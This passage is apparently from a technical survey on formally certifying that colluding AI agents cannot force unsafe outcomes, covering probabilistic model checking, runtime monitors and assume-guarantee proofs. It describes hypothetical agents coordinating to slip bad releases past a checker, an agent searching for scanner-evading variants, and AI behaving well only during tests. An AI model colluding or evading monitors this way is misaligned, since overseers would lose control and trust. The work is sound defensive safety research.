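- The probabilities are formulas in a fixed number of unknown parameters.
- The probabilities are formulas in any number of unknown parameters.

Parameters can express links between probabilities, which independent intervals cannot do. In one example, two companies either treat their wastewater or discharge it into a river. When only one of them treats its water, the river's quality rises from normal to high with probability 0.5 + x, and high quality lasts another step with probability 0.75 − x, where x is unknown but between 0 and 0.25. The probability of high quality after two steps is the product of these, which is never below 0.375. Independent intervals would allow both probabilities to be 0.5 at once, giving a product of only 0.25. An engineer could likewise write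 the miss probabilities of the scanners that average 0.10 as 0.10 + x and 0.10 − x.

The table shows upper bounds on how hard the checks are. A claim about all behaviour holds if every strategy of every agent meets some limit on the probability of reaching a target.

| How the probabilities vary | Claims about all behaviour | Probabilistic ATL with bounded memory |
|---|---|---|
| by at most ε each | P | Σ₂ᴾ |
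| with a fixed number of parameters | NP ∩ co-NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| with any number of parameters | ∀ℝ | Σ₃ℝ |

P contains problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP ∩ co-NP contains problems for which a program can check evidence for either a "yes" or a "no" answer in polynomial time. Σ₂ᴾ contains problems for which a program could guess an answer and confirm it in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NP problems. ∀ℝ contains problems that reduce to asking whether polynomial inequalities hold for all real values of their variables, and Σ₃ℝ allows three alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all" over real numbers. Berthon and colleagues do not prove matching lower bounds, so some of the problems they study may be easier than these classes suggest.

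### An attacker who succeeds less than 20% of the time

One of their formulas has exactly the form of a safety certificate:

¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩^(≥0.2) F (access ∧ ¬securityCheck)

This formula means that attacker a has no strategy with a probability of 0.2 or more of gaining access without a security check. Robust model checking is meant to confirm that this remains true when the probability of a successful attack or of detection changes. Using the results this way has three problems.

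The two Σ₂ᴾ results apply only to coalitions with deterministic strategies. In the pipeline, with m between 0.05 and 0.15, every deterministic plan fails against a checker that inspects the right channel, except when the scanner misses, so its guaranteed chance of success is at most 0.15. The certificate "the builder and the deployer cannot reach U with probability 0.2" would therefore pass for the whole range, even though the agents can succeed with probability at least 0.525 by tossing a coin. Only the Σ₃ℝ result allows strategies with coin tosses.

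Another problem is that the definition and the proofs order the quantifiers differently. The definition requires the formula to hold in each admissible model separately. A negated formula such as the attacker's therefore holds only if C has no winning strategy in any admissible model, even when it may choose a different strategy for each one. This is the strong claim that a certificate needs. But the proofs in the appendix fix a strategy for C before letting the probabilities vary. If no single strategy works for all the probabilities, the procedure treats ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ as false and the negated formula as true. The proof for any number of parameters states explicitly that for every strategy of C, some choice of probabilities and some reply by the others defeat it.

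In the two-scanner example, a single parameter that is either 0 or 1 can record which scanner is broken. The agents can force an unsafe release in both models, so the claim that they cannot reach U with probability 0.9 is false under the definition. The claim is true under the procedure in the proofs, because no single strategy reaches U with probability 0.9 in both models. A tool built from these proofs could therefore certify a system that is unsafe in every admissible model.

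For a formula without the negation, such as "these buildings can keep their energy supply adequate with probability 0.8", the order in the proofs is stricter, and it suits a coalition that must commit to a plan before it knows the probabilities. To match the definition for an attacker, a program would have to guess the probabilities together with C's strategy and test the pair against every defence. Berthon and colleagues do not give such a procedure.

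Another problem with the ε version is that it allows transitions that have probability zero in the original model. In the river example, the quality normally falls by one level when both companies discharge their wastewater. With ε = 0.05, one of the admissible models lets it fall from high to low in a single step, which was impossible in the original. An admissible model may therefore also give every state a small probability of moving to an unsafe one, and over an unbounded horizon this eventually causes harm with probability 1. Under the definition, the attacker formula is then false for every system whose model has an unsafe state, however small ε is.

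The procedure in the proofs can give the opposite answer. In the pipeline with a queue and perfect inspections, the agents have no chance of reaching U in the original model. That model is admissible, so no strategy succeeds in all the admissible models, and the procedure would issue the certificate. An engineer who wants a useful result can avoid the ε version, use parameters only for the uncertain transitions, and leave the zero probabilities fixed.

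No software for the method exists yet. Berthon and colleagues describe their framework as a foundation for future tools and write that it is "still too early" to implement robust techniques of this kind for systems with several agents.

### Fixing the checker first

An engineer can avoid most of these difficulties by deciding how the checker behaves before running the analysis. The certificate then becomes a claim about all behaviour:

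*Whatever the remaining agents do, and whichever admissible model is right, the probability of reaching U is below d.*

Every quantifier in this claim is a "for all", so their order doesn't matter. The claim also covers agents that randomize their choices, see the whole state and remember everything. This leaves a model with a single decision-maker, C, and uncertain probabilities. Berthon and colleagues rely on an earlier result by Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska that such models can be checked in polynomial time when the probabilities are given as intervals, and PRISM-games already supports models of this kind. The engineer still has to keep the probabilities of impossible transitions at exactly zero.

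Suppose the company programs the pipeline's checker to toss a fair coin each round to choose which channel to inspect. Whichever channel the agents release on, the checker inspects the wrong one half the time. The other half of the time, it inspects the right one but misses the release with a probability of at most 0.15. The probability of an unsafe release is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15 = 0.575, the same worst case as in the full game.

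The checker's inspection probability can also be an interval. Suppose the company can establish only that the checker inspects channel 1 in 45% to 55% of rounds, with no pattern the agents could use. The agents may then face a checker that inspects their channel 45% of the time, in which case they succeed with a probability of up to 0.55 + 0.45 · 0.15 = 0.6175. A certificate for a threshold of 0.6 therefore fails, although it passes with a fair coin.

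## How accurately can the environment of deployed AI agents be modelled?

A company can describe its agents' permissions almost exactly, because it sets them. It can also measure a scanner's miss rate to within about a percentage point. But it cannot easily measure how much a capable agent could achieve by looking for weaknesses, because ordinary records contain few examples of agents doing that. Researchers have built formal models of single language-model agents and of their plans, but none of the published work checks what a coalition of such agents could force in a live deployment.

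### What goes into the model

The table for the release pipeline fits on half a page, but two real coding agents might have a command line, a code repository, cloud accounts and a chat channel. To describe them as a concurrent game structure, an engineer has to supply these parts:

| Part of the game | In a deployment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Actions of C | tool calls that the agents' accounts permit | permissions |
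| States | files, access rights, queued releases, messages | the engineer's choice of relevant facts |
| Transitions with a certain result | what the server does after a permitted call | code and configuration |
| Transitions that involve chance | missed detections, network failures | measurements |
| Behaviour of the opponents | how the checker, human approvers, customers and other agents respond | measurements or worst-case assumptions |

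The company's own design settles most of the first three rows, while the last two need estimates.

An agent with a command line has too many actions to list, since there are about 10⁹⁹ possible 50-character commands alone. The engineer has to group commands by what they can change, and the permissions of the agent's account are a good basis for this. If the builder's account can write only to channel 1, no command the builder types can write to channel 2. The model must give each group every effect that any command in it could have.

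The state should include everything that one agent can write and another can read, because agents can coordinate through it. This includes messages, shared notes, and less obvious places such as file names.

People are the hardest part to model, because an inability certificate assumes that a human approver could always give the answer that stops the agents. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests listing the ways a person might behave and requiring the safety property to hold for each. In a game, this amounts to adding the approver to the coalition C with a limited list of actions.

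Even the number of agents may be unknown, for example if a coding agent can start copies of itself. In *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2020) argue that fixing the number of agents at design time is unrealistic in many scenarios, such as drone swarms. Their method describes one agent as a template and checks probabilistic ATL properties for any number of copies. In their models, the next state can depend on which actions agents took, but not on how many agents took each action, so a rule like "two approvals required" cannot be modelled directly.

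### How exact the designed part can be

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that PocketFlow, a small framework that connects language models to tools, obeys its policy. The paper models the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any value of type Action, and the proof covers every such value. The proof matches each step of the program with a step of a simpler model, much as alternating simulation matches a real system with its model.

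The result covers harms that require an outside effect, such as deleting files, sending data over the network or making payments. It does not cover whether the AI tells the truth. It also assumes that every outside effect passes through the typed interface, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Bugs in the operating system or the hardware can break that assumption. Their example is Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade. During that time, an engineer who read every permission correctly could still have been wrong about what the permissions prevented.

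### Measuring one probability

Suppose the company tests a scanner on n bad releases and counts the misses. If the tests are independent and take place under the same conditions, Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed share differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²).

| Permitted error ε | Tests needed | Time at 20 tests a day |
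|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 740 | 37 days |
| 0.01 | about 18,400 | 2.5 years |
| 0.001 | about 1.84 million | 250 years |

These numbers are for one state and one joint action. In the pipeline, only two of the eight entries for N involve chance, one per scanner, so about 1,500 tests in total can measure both within 0.05. In a model with 1,000 such entries and the same number of tests per entry, up to 50 of the estimates could be expected to miss by more than 0.05. For 95% confidence that all 1,000 are within 0.05, each entry needs about 2,100 tests, or 2.1 million in total.

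An engineer can save most of this work by assuming that a scanner has the same miss probability in every state, but that assumption may be wrong. Some combinations of state and action hardly ever occur in normal use, so the company has to stage them in a test environment, which may differ from the real one.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a probability near 1/2, so its bounds are loose when failures are rare. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which is based on the exact distribution of the number of failures. For 20 misses in 1,000 tests, this method gives an upper bound of about 0.029 on the miss probability, compared with 0.059 from the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. The engineer can use 0.029 as the upper end of an interval in an interval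 game, and the resulting certificate holds with 95% confidence.

Error estimates for individual tools also don't show how failures are correlated. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example in which a classifier assigns two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being sensitive. The probability that at least one is sensitive is 0.59 if the two are independent, but 0.70 under the worst-case dependence. Unless the engineer has evidence about the dependence, their method computes an upper bound that holds for every possible dependence.

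### Events that never appear in the data

If an event has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So a thousand clean inspections show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss probability is below 0.003. To exclude a leak probability of one in a million with the same confidence, the company needs about 3 million clean trials, which would take 300 days at 10,000 a day.

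A guarantee with no time limit requires certain events to have probability exactly zero. Trials can't establish this, however many pass without the event occurring, so it has to be established from the design, for instance by proving that the server rejects uploads without credentials.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt et al., 2025) learns a random process from an agent's recorded runs and checks it with PRISM. The learned model can either treat transitions that never occurred as impossible or give a small positive probability to every transition that the rules of the domain allow. For household tasks in a simulator, the second option needs between 530 and 100,000 runs to keep errors in the computed probabilities within 0.1 with 95% confidence. For driving, where some transitions have probabilities below 1 in 100,000, it needs an impractically large number of runs. *ProbGuard* treats unseen transitions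 as impossible there, which requires only 185 to 1,016 runs for a single property.

Their experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, which was enough for useful warnings but far too few for the formal guarantee. They also point out that the guarantee would not cover a poor choice of states. The learned process describes how one particular agent behaved, so it does not show what another agent could do with the same tools.

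### Agents that look for the gap

Another problem is that the trials come from agents that were not trying to break anything, and more data of the same kind would not solve it. Suppose a server has a bug that opens a third channel after six particular tool calls in a row. An agent that picks at random among 20 tools makes those six calls about once in 64 million attempts, but an agent that reads the source code and notices the bug can make them on its first attempt.

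Strategic behaviour can also change a probability that the company has measured correctly. Suppose the scanner misses 2% of bad releases, so the value of the pipeline is 0.51. The builder then gets a copy of the scanner and tests 100 variants of a bad release on it before uploading one. If the misses are independent, at least one variant passes with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. The 2% figure was correct for releases that had not been selected this way, but the builder uploads a variant that passed if there is one, which raises the value to about 0.93.

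Solko-Breslin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker knows the tools' failure rates but cannot influence when the tools fail. They suggest two possible justifications for this assumption. Either the tool only processes input that the attacker cannot affect, or it is robust to the changes that the attacker can make. Whether either holds for a given tool is outside the scope of their work. The first does not hold for the scanner in the pipeline, because the builder writes the releases, and the second would need a separate proof.

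An engineer who cannot justify the assumption should treat the scanner's mistakes as a choice made by C. In that model, the agents can get every bad release through, so the certificate fails. The company might respond by hiding the scanner's code from the agents and limiting uploads, so that the builder cannot search for a variant that gets past the scanner.

The company can also pay people, or instruct other AI agents, to search for gaps. Any gap they find is real, but finding none shows only that these searchers failed with the time and skill they had. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

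### Data that go out of date

A company that runs 20 tests a day needs two and a half years to get the error below 0.01, and by then it has probably replaced both the scanner and the agents.

Retraining does not affect a plain inability certificate, but it can affect one that contains a probability. The company measured the miss probability on releases written by the old builder. A new builder may write longer code or use different libraries, and the scanner may handle these worse. That would break the condition in Baheri and Wei's theorem that an action's result must not depend on which controller chose it. To restore the condition, the engineer has to add the relevant features of a release to the model and measure more entries.

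People's behaviour also changes. An approver who reads every request in the first week may approve most of them unread by the tenth. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles safely, but then human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. They advise developers to assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI is likely to create new situations itself.

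Intervals cover drift within their bounds, but an engineer cannot tell from old data how wide the bounds must be next year. The engineer can give recent tests more weight, but the estimates then rely mainly on a smaller number of tests.

### Formal checks of language-model agents

Some researchers avoid these problems by using environments whose rules they already know. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, tested small open-weight language models in simple games, such as crossing a frozen lake of 16 squares without falling into a hole. Their program describes each reachable state to the language model in words and turns the reply into a move. It then passes the resulting random process to the model checker Storm, which calculates the exact probability of an accident.

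This works only if the language model always gives the same reply to the same description, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds. The language model also has no memory and plays alone. The language models generally did worse than neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which an earlier tool, COOL-MC, can check in the same way.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) checked plans instead of agents. A language model translated each written plan and its goal into a state machine and a temporal-logic formula, and the model checker NuSMV decided whether the plan worked. Among cases that produced a verdict, GPT-5's translations led to the right one 95.9% of the time. Another 6.9% of all cases produced no verdict, and counting those as failures lowers the figure to about 89%. The formal step lowered accuracy here, since GPT-5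 was right 99.6% of the time when it judged the plans directly. The step might still have been worthwhile if the state machines were reliable evidence, but several passed the check without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do.

The review of 38 studies by Dantas and colleagues reports similar results. In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language, and 96.1% of the translations were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These models are old and newer ones probably do better, but the errors matter because a model checker cannot detect that a valid translation has the wrong meaning. The checked plans in the review had only 5 to 30 actions, whereas a long software task can take hundreds.

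Another study in the review, AgentProof, extracts a graph from the code that connects several agents and checks it before deployment. It handles graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a rule about human approval. This method is close to what a company would want for the designed part of its model, but it works only if the developers wrote down the workflow in advance, and many agents choose their next step while running.

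### Letting a language model write the game

Writing a game by hand for every deployment would be slow, but a language model could generate one. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models descriptions of nine simple games, three times each. They asked for stochastic games with several players, each of whom may see only part of the state. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were consistent (their probabilities added up to 1, for example), but only 28 matched the researchers' version.

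| Language model | Share of the researchers' version reproduced | Share of the generated game that the researchers' version supports | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1 |

The second number is lower than the first for every language model, and Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the models' main error is adding structure. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so the results may understate what the models can do. A game can also lose points for a harmless difference, such as splitting one state into two.

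The scores also do not show whose powers the errors affect, so even with a high score, an engineer would not know whether the game could produce a false certificate or only a false alarm.

Language models are better at writing the formula. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, collected 1,100 English requirements with their ATL or ATL\* translations. The best model they trained got the meaning right in 84% of test cases, and the best commercial model in 86%. Some of the sentences are ambiguous in a way that matters for collusion. "The builder and the deployer cannot force an unsafe release" may mean that neither can do it alone or that the two cannot do it together, and only the second reading rules out a joint plan. But an inability certificate is only one line long, so an expert can write it by hand with far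 less work than the game takes.

None of these studies covers a coalition of language-model agents in a live deployment. Dantas and colleagues list verification of interacting agents, including collusion, among their ten open problems. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that no known work connects this kind of model checking with language-model agents that negotiate. It checks individual messages rather than the full state space, which would take too long to check in a running system.

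### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Inability certificates belong to a family of proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. Each proposal has a safety specification, a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the AI meets the specification in that model. In an inability certificate, the specification is the ATL formula, the world model is the game, and the verifier is the model checker.

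Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of dangerous systems need this kind of evidence because tests cannot provide it. Testers can overlook a serious failure, and someone may have planted a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find. An AI system might also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. They compare this with early bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, might search for conditions that its designers overlooked.

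"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is near the bottom. Above it are models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked, and above those are models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. At the top is a specification that holds in every possible world and so needs no world model.

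The main objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. For deployed agents, there may also be no way to confirm that a model is accurate, even when it is, because the relevant events are rare, strategic agents look for what the tests missed, and the data go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection about complexity.

Their first reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is sound, but it requires a value for ε. Measurements can provide one for a scanner that faces ordinary releases, but there is no series of trials from which to estimate ε for a forgotten channel or an undiscovered bug.

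Their second reply is that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a good model of the world. So if such systems are possible, good models are possible too. However, a certificate has to cover every plan, while an attacker only needs to predict the results of one that works. A model inside a neural network is also of little use to a verifier unless people can extract and check it.

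The third and most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a formal model they are at least explicit. A company that trusts its tests also assumes that the scanner will perform as it did last month, and may never have written that down. Formal models are therefore no worse than the alternatives in this respect, but their assumptions may still be false, and readers may trust a proof more than those assumptions justify.

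Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a vision for the next generation of agents, which would learn models that a program can verify. It cites research in which the error of a learned model can be measured. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to use, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates.

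Djaffal and colleagues add that many everyday situations have no single correct model to compare with. In one group of scenarios, they described the same situation with and without naming the country, and this changed the structure of the game for most of the language models. Without a correct model, an engineer cannot tell which of the two games is wrong.

The clearest progress has come from proving narrower claims. Moon and Varshney model nothing beyond the agent's interface, and their result holds only if nothing can bypass that interface. A company could similarly try to prove that software in the release pipeline reaches customers only through the two channels and only after an inspection. It would not need to predict what customers do with a release, but it would still have to find out how often the inspection fails when the builder has designed the release to pass.

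## Can the model's assumptions be enforced or checked while the agents run?

A company can enforce some of the model's assumptions, so that the agents cannot violate them, and monitor others while the agents run. Enforcement is better where possible, because a monitor may detect a transition missing from the model only after the agents have taken it. The company can also split the proof into parts, so that changing one component does not always require repeating the whole analysis.

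### Making transitions impossible

The inability certificate for the release pipeline relies on there being no third channel. The engineer can search the server for one, or the company can configure the server to accept only the requests listed in the model. Such an allow-list also blocks actions nobody thought of, which a list of forbidden actions can't do. Isolation restricts whole programs in the same way. For example, the agents can run on a machine whose only connection to customers is the release queue.

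The engineer then only has to ask whether every action must pass the server's check, instead of whether the model lists every action. Moon and Varshney's proof depends on the same condition, effect exclusivity. The condition can fail, but it concerns a fairly small piece of software that experts can review.

An inability certificate stays true if the coalition C loses actions, but it can become false if the checker does. For example, an emergency lockdown that also disables the checker's account might leave nobody able to stop a queued release.

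A cap on attempts deals with small leaks. In the version of the pipeline with a queue, suppose each inspection lets a bad release through with probability δ = 0.001. With unlimited retries the value is 1. The company can change this as follows:

1. The server counts the blocked releases.
2. When the count reaches k, the server moves to H and the agents stay halted.
3. The engineer adds the count to the state, which replaces N with k copies of itself.

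No run can reach U after the kth attempt, so "the agents never reach U" now means the same as "the agents do not reach U within k attempts". The finite-horizon bound 1 − (1 − δ)^k therefore applies however long the system runs. To keep the risk at or below d, the company needs

k ≤ ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − δ).

| Leak per attempt (δ) | Largest k for a risk of 1% | Largest k for a risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
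| 0.01 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 51 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 512 |

The count has to cover all agents and all sessions. Fifty agents with 20 attempts each can make 1,000 attempts in total, which raises the risk to 63%. If the count for a single pair resets every working day, 20 attempts a day add up to 5,000 a year, and the risk is above 99%. If a manager can reset the counter, the model has to include that action.

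If the model could be wrong at any step, not just at an attempt, the company can cap the total number of steps instead. A time limit helps only if speed is also limited, because a faster agent takes more steps in the same time.

Limits also make agents less useful. The review by Dantas and colleagues includes a study of agents that handle transactions, in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate most of their main findings at the lowest level of certainty. The study still illustrates how blocking individual actions differs from certifying a system, since the backward search used for certification covers every route in the model.

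### Comparing each step with the model

Runtime verification uses a program called a monitor, which compares a system's behaviour with a formal specification. As *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains, a monitor may only log a failure or alert a person, whereas runtime enforcement prevents the behaviour. To keep a certificate tied to the running system, the monitor can use the model itself as the specification:

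```
in each round:
    read the current state and the requested actions
    if the table does not list these actions in this state:
        refuse them and withdraw the certificate
    otherwise carry them out and read the next state
    if the table does not allow this next state:
        halt the agents and withdraw the certificate
```

The monitor can run the first test before an action takes effect, but the second only afterwards. If the agents request a release on a third channel that the model omits, the monitor can refuse it. If the scanner for channel 1 is broken, the monitor detects this only after a release that should have led to H has reached customers. Withdrawing the certificate is then correct, but it can't stop that release.

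Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove a similar distinction for machines such as cars and aircraft. They build on ModelPlex, a method that derives monitors from a verified model and proves the monitors correct. As long as every observed step fits the model, the safety proof also covers the real machine. If the controller makes a decision that the model does not allow, a fallback can replace it before it takes effect, which keeps the machine safe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes such a monitor as placed between the controller and the actuators, where it can veto the controller's decisions. If the surroundings deviate from the model, however, the monitor can detect this only from the effects. Recovery is then guaranteed only if the fallback acts from the state in which the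 deviation began, but that moment has passed by the time the monitor detects the deviation.

A monitor should therefore raise an alarm before the harm occurs. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, a car must stay at least one foot from other cars. An alarm at one foot may come too late to prevent a collision, so the monitor has to check the stopping distance at the current speed. In ATL, the backward search finds the states that should trigger the alarm, which are those from which C can force U. In the pipeline with a maintenance mode M, these states include M, so the monitor should refuse the switch to M instead of waiting for a release. A missing transition that leads directly to U gives no such warning.

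Wrong probabilities are harder to detect than wrong transitions, because no single step contradicts a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The monitor has to count outcomes, and it needs thousands of observations to detect small errors. In the pipeline, every miss on a real bad release is the harm the company is trying to prevent, so it has to collect its counts from staged releases that cannot reach customers.

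*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) handles several doubtful assumptions at once. The engineer identifies assumptions that are sufficient for safety, then builds a monitor for each to estimate how likely it is to hold. Calibration on data should ensure that assumptions rated 0.9 hold about 90% of the time. A formula then combines the ratings. For example, if safety needs two independent assumptions rated 0.9 and 0.8, the combined rating is 0.72. If each monitor's error is bounded, the method also bounds the error of the combined rating. But the calibration data may not include agents that look for weaknesses.

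Researchers have begun to apply monitors to language-model agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) studied temporal-logic monitors offline, on records of tool calls. The ProbGuard monitor of Wang, Poskitt and colleagues uses its learned model to predict how likely trouble is, so that it can intervene early. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in such agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%, but they note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

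### What one run shows about a coalition

A monitor can examine only the run that happens, but a certificate covers every strategy. In *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferrando and Malvone (2022) worked out what can be inferred from that run. Their method is meant for the undecidable case, in which agents see only part of the state but remember everything.

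1. A program extracts parts of the model in which every agent can tell all the states apart. It makes two versions of each part. In the pessimistic one, every exit leads to a state where no label is true, and in the optimistic one, to a state where every label is true.
2. The model checker MCMAS checks pieces of the formula on these parts. What a coalition can achieve in the pessimistic version, it can also achieve in the full model. What it cannot achieve in the optimistic version, it cannot achieve in the full model either.
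3. The program removes the ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ symbols from the rest of the formula, and a monitor evaluates the resulting temporal formula on the observed run. The monitor's verdict is "true" if every continuation of the run would satisfy the formula, "false" if none would, and "unknown" otherwise.

Ferrando and Malvone prove that a "true" verdict shows only that all the agents together can bring about the property. A "false" verdict shows only that some run violates the property, which means the empty coalition cannot guarantee it. Neither verdict establishes what a coalition of some but not all of the agents can do.

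If the monitor for F unsafe records an unsafe release in the pipeline, the company learns that the builder, the deployer and the checker can together reach U, which the table already showed. It does not learn whether the builder and the deployer can force U, because the checker may have guessed wrong. If no unsafe release happens, the monitor's verdict stays "unknown" forever. So a run that fits the model can neither confirm nor refute an inability certificate.

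(The paper's soundness theorem claims more, because its proof infers from a "false" verdict that even all the agents together cannot achieve the property. That does not follow. In the pipeline, some runs reach U, but all three parties together can stay safe if the agents always pick different channels. The two results above are unaffected.)

Ferrando and Malvone also assume that the observed run belongs to the model, so their method cannot detect a channel that the model omits. An engineer who uses it still needs a monitor that compares each step with the table.

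In tests on random models, 10,000 for each level of missing information, more than 80% of the tool's verdicts were conclusive. No benchmark of realistic models existed, so the rate for real systems may differ. Preparing the monitors takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Once running, a monitor does only constant work per event, which makes it practical for long runs.

### Splitting the proof

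In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer proves that one component is safe if the rest of the system satisfies a stated assumption, and proves separately that the rest does satisfy it. For the pipeline with a queue, the assumption could be "whenever a release is waiting, the checker inspects its channel and catches it". The two proofs are then:

- The server never reaches U with any checker that satisfies the assumption, whatever the agents do.
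- The real checker satisfies the assumption.

The company has to repeat only the second proof if it replaces the checker, and only the first if it changes the queue software and the assumption stays the same.

The second proof may be impossible if the checker is a neural network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces it with a monitor. A program first confirms that the other components would be safe if the network made no mistakes. It then computes the weakest assumption about the network that keeps them safe, which is the one that excludes no more of its behaviour than necessary. At runtime, the monitor checks whether the network's outputs satisfy this assumption. A monitor for a pipeline checker would also need an independent way to recognize a bad release, because the checker's outputs alone would not show whether an approval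 was correct.

Probabilities make it harder to split a proof. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski, 2025) gives an example in which each of two agents can reach its own goal with probability 0.9. The probability that the pair reaches both goals is zero, rather than the roughly 0.8 one might expect, because no run reaches both.

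They therefore propose five schemes that combine the agents' strategies before they calculate any probability. The most straightforward one has three steps:

1. For each member of the coalition, find a strategy that achieves a partial goal with certainty, given an assumption about the member's neighbours.
2. Check that the neighbours satisfy the assumption.
3. Fix all these strategies in the full model, and compute the lowest probability of the overall goal against any behaviour of the others.

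It follows that the coalition can achieve the overall goal with at least this probability. This form suits a prevention certificate, with the overseers as the coalition and "always safe" as the goal. In the pipeline with a queue and a cap of 20 attempts, the partial goals include that the server holds every release until the inspection is over and that the checker always inspects the right channel. With a leak of 0.001, the third step shows that the system stays safe with probability at least 0.98. The agents therefore cannot reach U with probability above 0.02, and the company also has a limit on what C can do.

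All five schemes are sound, so a conclusion is true whenever its conditions are met. Only one is complete, in what Jamroga and colleagues call a relatively weak sense. It divides the coalition into groups, and a suitable division exists, but the engineer has to find both the division and the right assumptions. The schemes also work for agents with partial views and perfect memory, where no general algorithm exists. But they allow the coalition only deterministic strategies, so they could not certify the original pipeline, where the checker has to toss a coin. Jamroga and colleagues report no experiments.

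Under the three-step scheme, a change to any component still means repeating the third step, which covers the whole system. That step is enough to prove the conclusion by itself, while the first two mainly serve to find good strategies. Repeating it takes much less computation than searching over strategies, and Jamroga and colleagues point out that older assume-guarantee methods for probabilistic systems could divide it further.

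### Agents that gain or lose access

In all the models so far, the available transitions stay the same during a run. A deployed agent, though, may gain a permission when somebody approves a request and lose it when the company revokes it. An engineer can represent this in ordinary ATL by adding the current permissions to the state, but ten on/off permissions multiply the number of states by 1,024.

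Several logics deal with such changes directly. They grew out of sabotage games, in which a traveller moves through a graph while a second player, the demon, removes connections. In security, the traveller represents a possible attacker and the demon represents the defender. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) translates these games into ATL\* and adds players who are uncertain about the situation.

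*On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) introduces three logics in which changes to the model are permanent, and compares them with the older obstruction logic. Every connection has a cost, and the formula limits the total cost of each player's changes per step. A player who adds connections is called the angel, even when it is helping an attacker.

| Logic | What can change | Model checking |
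|---|---|---|
| Obstruction logic | the demon blocks connections for one step | polynomial time |
| Strategic Deconstruction Logic | the demon removes connections permanently | PSPACE-complete |
| Strategic Construction Logic | the angel adds connections permanently | PSPACE-complete |
| Strategic Update Logic | both act at the same time | in EXPSPACE |

Obstruction logic can express a company briefly blocking a tool when an agent is about to misuse it, but not closing a route long before the agent gets there, because that requires removing the route permanently. *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2024) and *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) extend obstruction logic to probabilities and real time.

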